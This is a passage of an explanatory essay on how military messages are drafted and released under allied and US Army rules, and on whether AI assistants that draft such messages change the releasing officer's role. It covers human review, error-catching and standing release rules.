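# Drafting and releasing military messages when an AI assistant writes them

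## Originator, drafter and releaser in military messaging

A formal message is a recorded communication from one military organisation to another, as distinct from personal mail or chat between individuals. Examples include reports of enemy contact, movement orders and supply requisitions. Allied forces divide the work of sending one into two functions. A drafter writes the text, and a releaser (also called the "releasing officer" in the manuals) authorises its transmission in the name of the command. The manuals call the command the originator because it is the sender.

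Staffs can now give the drafter's work to an AI assistant, a language-model system that writes text and can also send it if it has the tools. People disagree about what the releaser's role should then be. Some say an officer must always release messages. Others would let the assistant release some traffic under rules that a commander approves in advance. Others point out that chat rooms and short changes to orders never fitted the division into originator, drafter and releaser, and some doubt that approving a finished draft with one click still checks anything. Each view depends on an idea of what release is for, and that idea comes from a procedure that armed forces designed with a person in every role.

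### The sender is a command

The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communication Instructions* (2004), better known as Allied Communications Publication 121, or ACP 121, defines the three roles. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States maintain it through the Board. The originator is the command, formation, unit or headquarters on whose authority a message is sent. The drafter is the person who composes it. The releasing officer approves its transmission on the originator's behalf and in the originator's name. The originator is responsible for both drafting and release, so a command cannot avoid responsibility for a message by blaming its drafter.

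ACP 121 gives no argument for treating an organisation as the sender, but there are clear reasons to do so. A staff captain has no power of her own to move a neighbouring battalion. Her headquarters may have that power, and keeps it when someone else covers her desk. According to *Draft, Review and Release*, a paper by the military messaging software company Isode, addressing messages to an organisation also means the sender does not need to know how it arranges its offices. A subject code on the message lets the receiving headquarters route it to the right desk. Even a message from one colonel to another goes from command to command. The drafter opens the text with the word "exclusive" and the two names, and the receiving staff hand it only to the recipient or his authorised representative.

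Navies use the same terms. *Preparing The Message*, a US Navy training text, adds that any command or activity may be an originator. *Originator, Drafter, Releasing Officer*, another Navy training text, says that the drafter is usually the communications officer or a department head, and that the commanding officer usually releases messages but may delegate the power to do so. This delegated power is called release authority, and commands often limit it by urgency or subject.

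These definitions separate functions but do not require different people to perform them. A commanding officer who writes and sends a message is both its drafter and its releaser. A command that wants a second person to review every message has to order that itself.

### What the drafter and the releaser each have to do

The Combined Communications-Electronics Board gives the releasing officer eight duties. The officer first decides whether the message is necessary, since a letter may be enough. The officer then checks the message type and addressees, the use of the proper form, and the drafting of the text. The officer also determines the security classification and the precedence, the urgency marking that sets how fast a message moves. The last two duties are signing the message and forwarding it for transmission.

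A fuller account of both roles is in the U.S. Army's *Record Communications and the Privacy Communications System* (1990), also known as Army Regulation 25-11. Paragraph 1-4 gives the drafter eight duties and the releasing officer eleven. Set side by side by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Drafter | Releaser |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's policy | No duty | Confirms that the message conforms to it |
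| Staff coordination | Obtains whatever the message needs | Confirms that staffing is complete |
| Classification | Assigns it, with a date or event for downgrading | Confirms both |
| Precedence | Assigns it | Confirms it for every addressee |
| Wording | Keeps the text clear, concise and as short as possible | Confirms the abbreviations; does not hold the message for grammar, punctuation or matters of taste |
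| Addresses | Takes them from the Army's address list | Confirms them, with office symbols where known |
| Means of delivery | Chooses between electrical transmission and mail or courier | Uses non-electrical delivery where possible for addressees on commercial service |
| Pace | Carries urgent messages by hand through review and approval | Signs throughout the day and lets no backlog form |
| The rules themselves | Knows the regulation and local directives well | Confirms that the drafter followed them |

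Most of the duties in the right-hand column are second checks of those in the left-hand column. Conformity with the commander's policy is the only judgement about a message's substance that the Army gave to the releaser alone. Someone outside the command would struggle to make that judgement, because much of what a commander wants is never written down.

The Army also told releasers not to delay a message for small improvements and not to let messages pile up, and both duties discourage careful reading. The regulation fairly describes the whole job as a "final administrative review and approval". Neither list requires anyone to establish that the facts in the text are true. That work presumably falls to staff coordination, where the section responsible for a fact sees it. A releaser who followed the Army's list exactly could pass a message with a wrong map reference if the right sections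 had agreed to it. The Navy asks for more, at least on paper. *Preparing The Message* makes the releaser responsible for validating the contents as well as for compliance with the drafting instructions.

The two texts also differ over who decides a message's classification and precedence. The Board has the releasing officer determine them, while the Army has the drafter assign them and the releaser confirm them. The Army's version is probably closer to how a busy headquarters works, since the drafter knows the subject and the releaser has many other messages to sign. It also means that the releaser starts from the drafter's choices.

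### Which of these rules are still in force

The 1990 regulation, AR 25-11, may no longer apply. It took effect on 3 October 1990 and was written for telecommunications centres and AUTODIN, the Defense Department's message-switching network at the time. Later Army regulations cover related subjects but do not list it among the texts they replace. The U.S. Army's *Army Information Management* (2002), or AR 25-1, told originators of record communications to choose the most operationally and cost-effective means of transmission. It superseded only its own 2000 edition, which had already set policy for the Defense Messaging System, AUTODIN's successor. The U.S. Army's *Telecommunications and Unified Capabilities* (2013), or AR 25-13, was a new regulation with chapters on telephones, satellites, long-haul circuits and collaboration tools, but none on drafting or releasing messages. The 2019 edition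 of AR 25-1 listed its 2013 edition and a set of Army directives as superseded, but not AR 25-11.

An army can withdraw a regulation by a separate notice, so these omissions do not show whether AR 25-11 is still in force. It is safer to read the two lists as a clear record of what the Army expected of each role in 1990 than as a current order.

The U.S. Navy lists the Telecommunications Users Manual, NTP 3, as its manual for preparing and electronically delivering organisational naval messages. According to a naval training text, an older edition, NTP 3(F), served the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard. *Naval Messages and GENADMINs*, a how-to page for Marine Corps administrative sections (a GENADMIN is a general administrative message), attributes its steps to the Navy's correspondence manual, so anyone who needs the binding rule should consult that manual. According to the page,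 the commander designates release authorities in writing, with different people for different message types and classification levels.

ACP 121 takes effect for NATO when the alliance's Military Committee directs it. The 2004 text is edition G. Isode works from the later edition I and describes the same drafter and releasing officer roles, along with a paper form that both complete. The definitions have stayed in use through several generations of equipment.

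### One message on paper

Suppose a brigade headquarters has to tell its division that a convoy will leave a day late, and also wants a neighbouring brigade to know. A logistics officer fills in a message form that follows the layout in ACP 121. She enters the brigade in the "from" block, the division under "to", because it must act, and the neighbour under "info". She writes the classification and a subject code, then proposes one precedence for the action addressee and another, normally the lowest, for the information addressee.

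Then she writes the text, keeping it short. She drops words such as "and", "for" and "the" unless the meaning depends on them. She gives the new departure time as six figures and a letter, so 061530Z means 3:30 p.m. Greenwich time on the sixth. If the place name is easy to misread, she may write it twice with the word "repeat" between, which the Board allows for preventing errors but not for emphasis. She puts her rank, name, branch and telephone number at the foot of the form and leaves the operators' spaces blank.

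Coordination comes next. The Board's list of releasing duties doesn't include it, so this step comes from national rules. The U.S. Army's lists assign it to the drafter. She needs the operations section to agree that the road will be free on the new day, and she must give anyone else with a stake a chance to object. If the message is Priority or higher, she carries it from desk to desk herself. The Marine Corps guide, *Naval Messages and GENADMINs*, adds a format review by the administrative chief or adjutant and requires classified content to go to the unit's security manager before release.

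The form now goes to the releaser, who in this headquarters might be the chief of staff. He asks whether the message is necessary, whether both addressees need it, whether the markings are right, and whether the commander would want the division to hear about the delay in these words. Then he signs the form and prints his name, rank, branch and telephone number beside the signature. Some nations take the message's official date and time from when the releaser signs, and others from when someone hands the form to the communications centre.

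In the traditional process Isode describes, an operator at the communications centre checks that someone entitled to sign the message has signed it, then transmits it. The operator need not understand the convoy. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board also requires supervisors to examine transmitted messages regularly, daily or weekly depending on local orders, to see whether releasing officers and communications staff are following procedure. In the Marine Corps version, a clerk finally files the released message in the unit's records.

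At least three people have handled the form by this point, and two of them have put their names on it.

### Precedence and handling times

There are four levels of precedence. The times below are the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's general objectives from the 2004 edition of ACP 121. That edition leaves the objectives for electronic message systems that use the X.400 standard to a separate publication.

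| Precedence | Time objective | Typical traffic | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | As fast as humanly possible, under 10 minutes | First report of enemy contact; recall of aircraft about to bomb friendly troops | Ahead of everything; interrupts lower traffic on the circuits involved |
| Immediate | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Follow-up contact reports; orders committing a reserve; distress | Ahead of lower traffic, which it interrupts if possible |
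| Priority | 1 to 6 hours | Orders for operations in progress; immediate movement of forces | Ahead of Routine, which it should interrupt only if the Routine message is very long |
| Routine | 3 hours to the start of the next working day | Projected plans, periodic reports, supply requisitions, most troop movements | After everything else; may wait overnight |

The convoy message is Routine if the convoy was due to leave next week, but Priority if it was due to leave tonight. The Board warns releasers that importance does not imply urgency. It also asks them to consider the recipient's local time, because a communications centre delivers everything above Routine on arrival, at any hour. An officer who marks an ordinary report Priority may wake somebody six time zones away to read it. If enough officers do this, the marking no longer distinguishes urgent messages from ordinary ones.

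These handling times run from when the communications centre accepts the message until delivery, so they exclude drafting, coordination and the wait for a signature. A Flash message could wait an hour on a releaser's desk and still meet its ten-minute objective. This is presumably why the U.S. Army told drafters to carry urgent drafts by hand and releasers not to let messages accumulate. A faster drafter, human or machine, saves time only before the handling times begin. If drafts arrive faster than the releaser can read them, the delay shifts from drafting to release.

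### The same message on a screen

Isode is a vendor, and its account of the electronic process covers what its own products can do, with little about how any headquarters uses them. The account is still useful because it presents the paper and on-screen procedures side by side.

The logistics officer now opens a web page instead of a form. If her role belongs to more than one organisation, she picks which one the message comes from. She then chooses a releaser from a list and can add approvers. When she finishes, the message goes to the first approver, who sees it as its final readers will and can approve or reject it. A rejected message returns to her for redrafting, with any comments from the approver. An approved message goes to the next person in the chain. Everyone in the chain can see where the message is and change its route. The releaser, who comes last, sees much the same screen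 with a "Release" button. Pressing it sends the message and notifies the drafter.

She can also send a draft to several reviewers at once, before the formal chain begins, and collect their answers. The software recognises four answers: approved, approved with a comment, rejected with a comment, and not reviewed. It treats "not reviewed" as no objection, but not as formal approval. Staff officers will know the paper equivalent, in which a section has not read the draft but does not want to delay it.

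The draft travels inside an outer message as a forwarded item, with a label that marks it as a draft for release. The outer message carries the comments and approvals, while the draft stays exactly as the drafter intends it to go out, with its own addressees and precedence. Unlike with the paper form, nobody retypes the text between the releaser's approval and transmission.

The printed form, the handwritten signature and the operator who typed the message into the system are gone. Isode presents the operator's removal as a saving of labour, and it is. But the operator was also a third person, besides the drafter and releaser, who had no stake in the text, checked the authorisation and could stop a message that lacked a proper signature. That check has moved into the settings. An administrator decides in advance which roles may draft, release or do both, and the software applies these permissions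 without assessing individual messages. The administrator can also let a role send certain messages without a releaser.

*Naval Messages and GENADMINs* sets out a Marine Corps procedure in which the operator of the unit's message account still submits the message after the release authority has signed, even though the system is electronic. In 2004, the Combined Communications-Electronics Board noted that a growing number of releasing officers would have direct access to message systems from their desks. It wanted them briefed to keep in close touch with communications staff, so that somebody could still control the volume of traffic in an emergency.

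Isode insists that whoever finally sends a message must still take formal responsibility for it, which may later include legal responsibility.

### What release does

Releasing a message, on paper or on a screen, does three separate jobs. They are easy to mistake for one because a single signature usually does them all.

The releaser, usually someone other than the drafter, checks the addressees, markings, staffing and fit with the commander's policy, and can send the draft back. How deep the check goes depends on whose rules apply, ranging from the Army's administrative review to the Navy's validation of contents.

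Release also gives the text the command's authority. It turns the convoy message from a logistics officer's opinion about when some trucks should leave into a statement from the brigade that the division can plan on. Even a badly written message with a wrong date in it is the brigade's message until the brigade corrects it. The authority to release therefore tends to go with the authority to decide. In an instruction for their own staff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2003) allowed the person with authority to make the final determination on a matter to release messages about it without going to a higher authority, once that person had met the instruction's other requirements.

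Release also identifies who is responsible for the message. On the paper form, the releaser signs and gives their name in capitals and a telephone number. If the convoy message turns out to be wrong, the division can ring that officer, and investigators know whom to question first.

The three jobs are checking a message, giving it the command's authority and putting a name to it. One can be done without the others, and in ordinary staff work this often happens. An approver in Isode's workflow may read every word and catch a bad date, but she only checks the message. Her approval does not send it or make it the brigade's. A chief of staff who signs forty messages without reading them gives each one the command's authority and his name but checks none of them. The division that receives them cannot tell from the messages that he did not read them. A commander who writes and releases his own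 message supplies the authority and the name, but nobody else checks his text.

A message may also lack the name of the person who released it. In Isode's system, rights belong to roles, such as chief engineer or fire officer, and several people may fill the same role on different shifts. A message released from such a role carries the organisation's full authority, but someone has to check the duty roster or the system's log to find out who released it.

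## The view that the assistant drafts and an officer always releases

Requiring an officer to release every message changes current practice the least. An AI assistant may write a message, but someone with release authority must approve each one before it goes out. Supporters see the assistant as a new way to do the drafter's job and leave the releaser's job unchanged. Parts of the US Army already work roughly this way, so there is some experience to judge the view by.

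### What assistants write in headquarters now

The fullest account comes from Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Their article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes how the brigade used AI tools at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army units fight a simulated enemy. The staff produced three complete brigade operations orders in about 23 hours each. Army headquarters try to use only a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to subordinate units, so a 23-hour order suits an operation about three days away. The captains say most brigade staffs are much slower during a rotation.

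For one of these orders, the lead plans officer put on a headset twelve hours into the planning cycle and talked through a defensive operation in front of a map. He described the routes, objectives and positions in sequence, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields. Software transcribed the twenty-minute discussion. Within thirty minutes of its end, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's required format. The captains consider this the most important use they found. They argue that planners think aloud, and that somebody normally has to turn that talk into formal paragraphs, which takes hours and loses some of the commander's meaning.

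The brigade used AI at four other points. When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines, and the staff sent the battalions a warning order (advance notice that lets them start preparing) within an hour. Another tool produced a structured first draft of the mission analysis from the planning documents. Once the planners had settled the scheme of manoeuvre, AI tools drafted paragraphs and timelines and did much of the work of keeping them consistent as details changed. The brigade executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions for a coordination meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

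Officers developed the courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, by hand at the map. No AI tool determined the commander's intent, selected the decisive operation, authorised fires, accepted risk or signed an order. The captains attribute this to command responsibility, not regulation. They write that the Army commissions officers to exercise that responsibility, and that officers cannot delegate it to a machine.

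The tools made mistakes that would matter in any kind of message. The drafts contained wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that coordinate movement. Some included plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Estimates of unit travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Any of these errors could have made units miss a meeting point or fire on their own side. The captains call the problem "hidden confidence" because the wrong passages were as polished as the right ones and the tools did not flag them. They say section chiefs caught the errors because the chiefs did not treat a draft as correct until they had validated it.

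These officers ran the trial themselves and liked the result. They don't say how many errors there were or how long checking took, and they make no comparison with a brigade working without the tools. Their account includes errors the section chiefs caught, but it can't include any errors that everyone missed. They also point out that the tools ran in a connected, unclassified setting that no enemy was trying to disrupt.

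Siegel's *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled “Drone Contact” Layer for Combat* includes a similar account from Colonel Ryan Bell, another officer of the division. It reports that his unit had its orders ready about 72 hours ahead during its own rotation. Bell said a brigade's order at the training centre usually appears about when the opposing force sends out its reconnaissance. He found AI helpful for analysing the mission but poor at developing courses of action.

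A staff college exercise let the software write more. In *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches tactics at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a two-week simulation in which 61 students played a division staff. The division needed a corps headquarters above it to give guidance and answer reports. The college had one officer for that job, a medical service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection. He used a language model with access to Army doctrine, the corps order and the students' own plans. The model generated battle damage assessments, enemy updates and daily reports on neighbouring divisions. When one of those divisions fell twelve hours behind in the scenario, the model produced two new intelligence requirements about the possible gap between the units.

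In earlier years the corps's summaries rarely ran past three pages. With the model they averaged twenty, and they included an updated commander's intent, which the brigade in Louisiana had reserved for the commander. The corps was imaginary, so the exercise is weak evidence about real orders, but it does show how easily one person can issue guidance on subjects he does not know well. Weist counts that as a benefit for training, but he also warns of invented details, automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it enough) and long products with little analysis. The college also fed the generated summaries back into the system as reference material. By the third day the model was forecasting enemy movements up to five days ahead, which Weist credits to this reuse of the summaries. An error in an early summary could presumably have spread in the same way.

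Researchers are also testing AI on the planning work that the brigade left to people. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares courses of action. Soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, telling the software what they wanted partly by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory has left for later study how the system affects the planning staff's responsibilities. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, an AI system took under a minute to produce plans, 97 percent of which were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, and one operator still called the output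 an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners had to finish. Bell's judgement about courses of action may therefore not last. Those who want an officer to release every message can accept that, since their view does not depend on the machine drafting badly.

Most people in the US Defense Department who use an assistant use a general-purpose one. The department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. In September 2026, officials gave different figures for how many people used it. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, quotes a deputy under secretary who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day. A day later, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said up to 2 million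 people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, put Stanley's figure slightly higher. The lower number may have been out of date, because Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had already reported it in early July.

Staff also build custom agents on the portal, which are assistants set up for particular tasks. Edwards gave a total of more than 100,000. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* gives the latest count, over half a million, but Google sponsored that page and supplies the tool for building the agents. None of these figures separates agents that draft messages from those that search files or fill in travel forms.

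At least one agent does work close to military messaging. A Pentagon task force built it to produce spot reports, short reports of something just observed, for officials protecting the 2026 football World Cup. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, said the agent cut reporting from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

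### Whether these systems can send what they write

The brigade in Louisiana used its tools for drafts, analysis and questions, and officers signed the orders. The staff college's model wrote for students in a simulation whose pace the faculty controlled. The Army Research Laboratory presents COA-GPT as a way to generate and compare plans and mentions no function for transmitting them. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil in August 2026, officials listed its main features as chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more to follow. Going by these descriptions, a person has to move the text from the assistant into a message system.

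Other military software comes closer to sending messages. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Defense One (2026) described agents as software that performs tasks for a user, such as running an email campaign, which involves sending messages. Agent Network has a different purpose, and in the Department of War's announcement Stanley said the system keeps human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

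Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, lets a user decide on a strike and send the order from one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. Bell also told Siegel about Strike-AI, a tool that recognises targets and automatically routes information over a digital network to request artillery or launch one-way attack munitions. This is a form of automatic sending, but Siegel presents it separately from the language models that help write orders.

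None of these accounts describes an AI assistant releasing a formal message in a command's name. Commands appear to reserve release for officers by choosing not to give assistants permission, since software that can send email could also operate a message account. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, is making such choices now. Its commander said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all of its agents' work while his staff decided which tasks agents could later do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

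### The case for keeping release with an officer

The allied rules have never set a condition on how a draft is produced. The releasing officer's duties in *ACP 121 (G)*, the 2004 edition of the allied instructions, all concern the message itself. The officer can perform them without knowing whether the drafter wrote every word, copied last week's report or adapted a template. Drafters have also long used parts that other people prepared. For example, the U.S. Army's 1990 regulation on record communications, AR 25-11, let them enter one number in place of a standing list of sixteen or more addressees.

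That regulation covered email as well as traditional messages. It required commands to release organisational email in line with the commander's delegation of signature authority, so the Army did not create a new role for the new medium. Supporters of the drafting view propose to treat the assistant the same way.

Their better argument is that a draft has no authority until an officer releases it. If an assistant invents a road junction, the mistake stays inside the headquarters until then. A command that carefully controls release can therefore accept drafts from almost any source, including one it does not trust. Commands have always had to do something like this with new officers, whose first drafts may be no better than an assistant's.

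The division of labour also matches what AI does well. Releasing a message belongs to the part of a headquarters that coordinates information and takes responsibility for it. *The Machine Staff* recommends leaving that part largely intact and using AI to shrink the part that produces information.

The 1990 lists apparently left fact-checking to staff coordination. The three captains propose a firmer arrangement, with "named validators by product class", so that a particular person answers for each kind of document. They also want version control and a single authoritative source of information. They say a brigade must have all of these before it adopts AI, and that a brigade without them is worse off with the tools than without.

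Named validators extend the old practice of staffing a message through the sections that know its subject. A section's agreement to a convoy message might once have meant that someone had read it carefully, or only that nobody objected. A named validator has a defined job and can be asked later whether she did it. Naming validators would also improve the process for messages that people write.

This view would be easy to adopt because a headquarters could start immediately with its existing forms, release authorities and records. If the assistant failed, staff could go back to typing the messages themselves.

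### The drafter's duties, one at a time

This view assumes that an assistant can do a drafter's work, which involves more than composing text. The U.S. Army's eight duties for drafters date from 1990 but are specific enough to test that assumption. In the table, "imitate" means that an assistant can produce the right kind of answer without access to the knowledge needed to make it correct.

| Drafter's duty | Can an assistant do it? | What limits it |
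|---|---|---|
| Know the regulation and local directives | Perform, while someone keeps its documents current | It will miss a restriction on message traffic that a commander imposed an hour ago, unless someone enters it |
| Use the official message addresses | Perform, with an automatic check against the address list | Tools at the training centre produced wrong unit designations |
| Keep the text clear, concise and short | Perform, with a firm limit on length | Products in the staff college exercise averaged 20 pages |
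| Assign the classification and downgrading date | Imitate | Harmless facts can become sensitive in combination |
| Apply protective markings to unclassified material | Imitate | The same problem, at a lower level |
| Choose the means of delivery and the precedence | Perform the first, imitate the second | Urgency depends on what the recipient is about to do |
| Obtain staff coordination | Only a person can do it | Other sections need someone to question and to hold to an agreement |
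| Carry urgent drafts through review by hand | Only a person can do it | Software can route a draft and send reminders, but cannot walk into a meeting |

An assistant can choose a message's precedence by imitation. It might mark the convoy message Priority because most convoy messages in its files were marked that way, while the logistics officer might choose Priority because she knows the trucks leave tonight. The two drafts look identical, and the difference appears only when the trucks are leaving next week and the assistant still writes Priority. A command could reduce such errors by connecting the assistant to the movement schedule, but someone would then have to keep the schedule accurate, which is difficult in many headquarters.

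Classification is harder because drafting can produce new sensitive information. At a conference in November 2026, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example, which MeriTalk reported. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next sixty days. The answer is an assessment of military weaknesses that none of the source documents contained, so an assistant that copied its sources' markings might mark it too low. Human drafters can make the same mistake, but they take longer to combine the four sources.

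Staff coordination is the duty an assistant cannot take over. The logistics officer asks the operations section whether the road will be free on the new day. The operations officer says yes, if the trucks clear a certain bridge by six in the evening. The logistics officer knows the drivers and the loading plan, so she can accept the condition, suggest seven o'clock instead or admit that she is not sure, and the operations officer can hold her to whatever she agrees to.

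An assistant could send the same question to the operations section and file the answer. It could also list the sections with an interest in the message and remind those that had not replied, which would save the officer a lot of time. But it cannot promise on its own authority that the trucks will clear the bridge; someone in logistics must have agreed. An operations officer with doubts would also still want a person to call them. The problem is worse if the operations section also lets an assistant answer its mail, because the record would then show that the two sections agreed when nobody in either had thought about the bridge.

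An assistant can therefore do much of the writing and some of the related clerical work. A person still has to do at least part of the drafter's job, as the Army defined it, for every message that requires coordination, and staffs need to decide what to call that person.

### Is the assistant a drafter or a drafter's tool?

Army writers describe the assistant both as a junior officer and as a tool, and sometimes the same person does both. In DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes doctrine manuals at Fort Leavenworth, recommends treating an assistant like "a resourceful and motivated young officer" who may not know everything. In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, he says it can serve as "essentially an editing tool" for adjusting reading level and tone. He was talking about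 manuals, so he didn't need to choose between the two descriptions. A message form, however, has a space for the drafter's name and telephone number, and someone has to decide what to enter there.

On the first reading, the assistant is the drafter. Calling it that is honest when a machine has composed the whole text, and it warns the releaser to read more carefully. The assistant resembles a young officer in that its work is uneven and needs supervision, but the comparison does not extend to responsibility. A lieutenant who is unsure of a grid reference can say so when she hands over the draft, and the brigade can call her back, correct her or stop giving her messages to write. The captains found that their tools gave no sign of which passages were wrong.

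On the second reading, the drafter on record is still a human, and the assistant is a tool she used, like a typewriter or a template. The brigade in Louisiana worked this way when its plans officer dictated the defensive operation. He typed nothing, but the plan was his, with contributions from the other officers in the room. The captains write that the machine "did not invent the tactical concept". It seems fair to call him the drafter, just as if he had dictated to a clerk.

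The existing definitions favour the second reading. *ACP 121 (G)* defines the drafter as "the person who actually composes the message", and the releasing officer is also a person. These words were written long before language models could draft messages, so nobody chose them to exclude AI. Read literally, they mean that a message composed by a machine has no drafter.

No known current rule names an AI assistant as a drafter or releaser, or forbids either role by name. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, since later editions of the allied instructions may differ and many units don't publish their procedures. The captains urge units to write limits on AI authorship into their standing procedures and expect the Army's planning manual to need a chapter on the subject eventually, which suggests a gap. The closest thing to a rule that they cite is the Defense Department's general framework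 for responsible AI, which requires that systems be traceable and that humans remain accountable for their use, and which would fit either reading.

The captains want units to prohibit AI authorship of the commander's intent, the decisive operation and any document that needs formal approval "without explicit human validation". Read literally, this would let an assistant write the commander's intent if somebody validated it. The captains were stricter in practice, so if a unit copied the sentence into its procedures, it would help to specify whether it meant the literal wording or the stricter practice.

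A weakness of keeping a human drafter on record is that the person named may not know the subject. The clearest example is the medical service officer in the staff college exercise. If he had been writing real messages for a real corps, he would have been the obvious person to list as the drafter of its targeting guidance. He could have told a releaser who telephoned him which documents he gave the model, but probably not why it moved aircraft from one division to another.

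A practical test is whether the named drafter can answer questions about the message without asking the assistant again. The plans officer at the map passes. The warning order is a closer case, because software picked the tasks out of the division's order and the staff had less than an hour to validate them. Officers who had read the original could still defend the result, though. The medical officer fails on fires and intelligence. If the person at the keyboard fails, the headquarters should list someone who would pass as the drafter, or have such a person validate the draft before release.

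The second reading is the better rule because it keeps a person available for coordination and questions and needs no change to the definitions. A command that adopts it should still record that an assistant wrote the text, since a releaser may reasonably read such a draft differently.

### When the releaser is the first person to read the message

Critics of this view object that under the old procedure at least one person, the drafter, had read a message carefully before it reached the releaser. If an assistant writes the message and a clerk forwards it unread, the releaser is the first person to see it. The releaser's checks under AR 25-11 then become the first review of the message, although the Army designed them as a second review, by an officer it also told to keep messages moving.

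Officers used to catch mistakes while writing messages. A logistics officer who does not know when the convoy will leave notices this when she reaches the line for the departure time, and she telephones to find out. An assistant that does not know the time can fill in a plausible one. The invented control measures at the training centre look like errors of this type. *The Machine Staff* makes a related point about planning, arguing that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one from scratch.

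Volume adds to the difficulty. At the speeds Hetrick reported for spot reports, a drafter could produce about thirteen in the time one used to take. A headquarters does not need to send thirteen times as many reports, and Hetrick said the tool gave officials more time to coordinate their response to events. But if drafters use some of the time saved to write more messages, the releaser must read them all, and reads no faster than before.

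Supporters can reply that the objection describes a badly run headquarters. In Louisiana, section chiefs read the drafts and found the wrong designations and travel times before an officer signed the order. Naming validators would make this review a requirement. A human drafter on record would also have to read the message before forwarding it, and would know that the releaser might call with questions. Even with its checks, the brigade finished each order in about 23 hours, so checking did not use up all the time that the tools saved.

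The rules never guaranteed two readers, since a commander may write and release his own message. Supporters sometimes cite this, but it does not help them much, because the commander knows what he meant to say and will usually notice if the text differs. An officer releasing a machine's draft has no such memory to compare it with.

The first reply is reasonable, but it depends on people who have the knowledge and time to check a draft. The brigade had both. Its section chiefs were present and working on the same plan, and the captains credit their training and discipline for the result. A small headquarters at three in the morning may have one tired officer who prompts the assistant, validates the draft and releases it. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably even a full staff finds errors in fluent text, because one brigade's account is not enough evidence.

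Plans for smaller staffs could also undo the reply. *The Machine Staff* recommends that cuts fall hardest on people who produce information and lightest on those with the experience to challenge it. In messaging, these are often the same people. The logistics officer who drafts the convoy message is also the person most likely to notice that the bridge closes at six. If a headquarters buys an assistant and then removes her post, an officer will still release every message, but the person most likely to catch that problem will be gone.

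## The view that an assistant may release some messages under standing rules

If an officer has to release every message, a brigade's daily fuel report waits for a signature just as an order to attack does. A standing release rule would let an AI assistant send any message that met a commander's conditions without waiting for a signature. The assistant would write and send the fuel report, and an officer would check the sent messages afterwards.

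No assistant now in use seems to release messages under standing rules. The idea behind this is old, though, because armies have never required the same rank of officer to release every message.

### How the Army graded release authority

The U.S. Army's 1990 regulation AR 25-11 required commanders to keep release authority to the minimum the mission needed and to assign it by rank and position (paragraph 4-9). More urgent messages generally needed a more senior releaser. A "division" in the table is an office within a headquarters, not a fighting formation.

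| Precedence | Army headquarters in Washington | Commands in the continental United States | Further delegation in those commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Directorate level or above | Commanders, deputy commanders and chiefs of staff of major commands and their main subordinate commands | In writing, to particular personnel |
| Immediate | Directorate level or above | The same three posts in major commands; commanders of subordinate commands and separate organisations | In writing, to as few extra positions as possible |
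| Priority | Division level or above | Also the heads and deputies of staff sections, and the heads of the main divisions within them | In writing, to extra positions as required |
| Routine | Lower levels, on specific subjects and with constraints | The same officials as for Priority | In writing, to a lower level, if the commander limits the subjects |

Overseas commands varied too much for a uniform policy, so the Army told their commanders to write their own restrictions with these as a guide.

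The bottom row is the best precedent for a standing rule. A commander could let a supply sergeant release only Routine messages about spare parts, without a senior officer reading them first. In the same paragraph, the Army required commanders to have messages reviewed after transmission for compliance with policy. A standing release rule would likewise combine a ceiling on precedence, a limited subject, written authority and a later review.

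The Army also told its communications centres not to validate or authenticate releasers' signatures. Commanders were responsible for controlling who released what. Operators therefore didn't check that an Army message was authorised, although other accounts of the paper process include that check. The system depended instead on the letter of delegation and the later review.

Even so, someone signed every message, and the sergeant with authority over spare parts had seen what she was sending. A standing rule lets the assistant send messages that nobody has seen. A unit could not have adopted such a rule on its own in 1990, because any departure from paragraph 4-9 needed written approval from an Army communications office in Virginia.

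### Send-direct rights in messaging software

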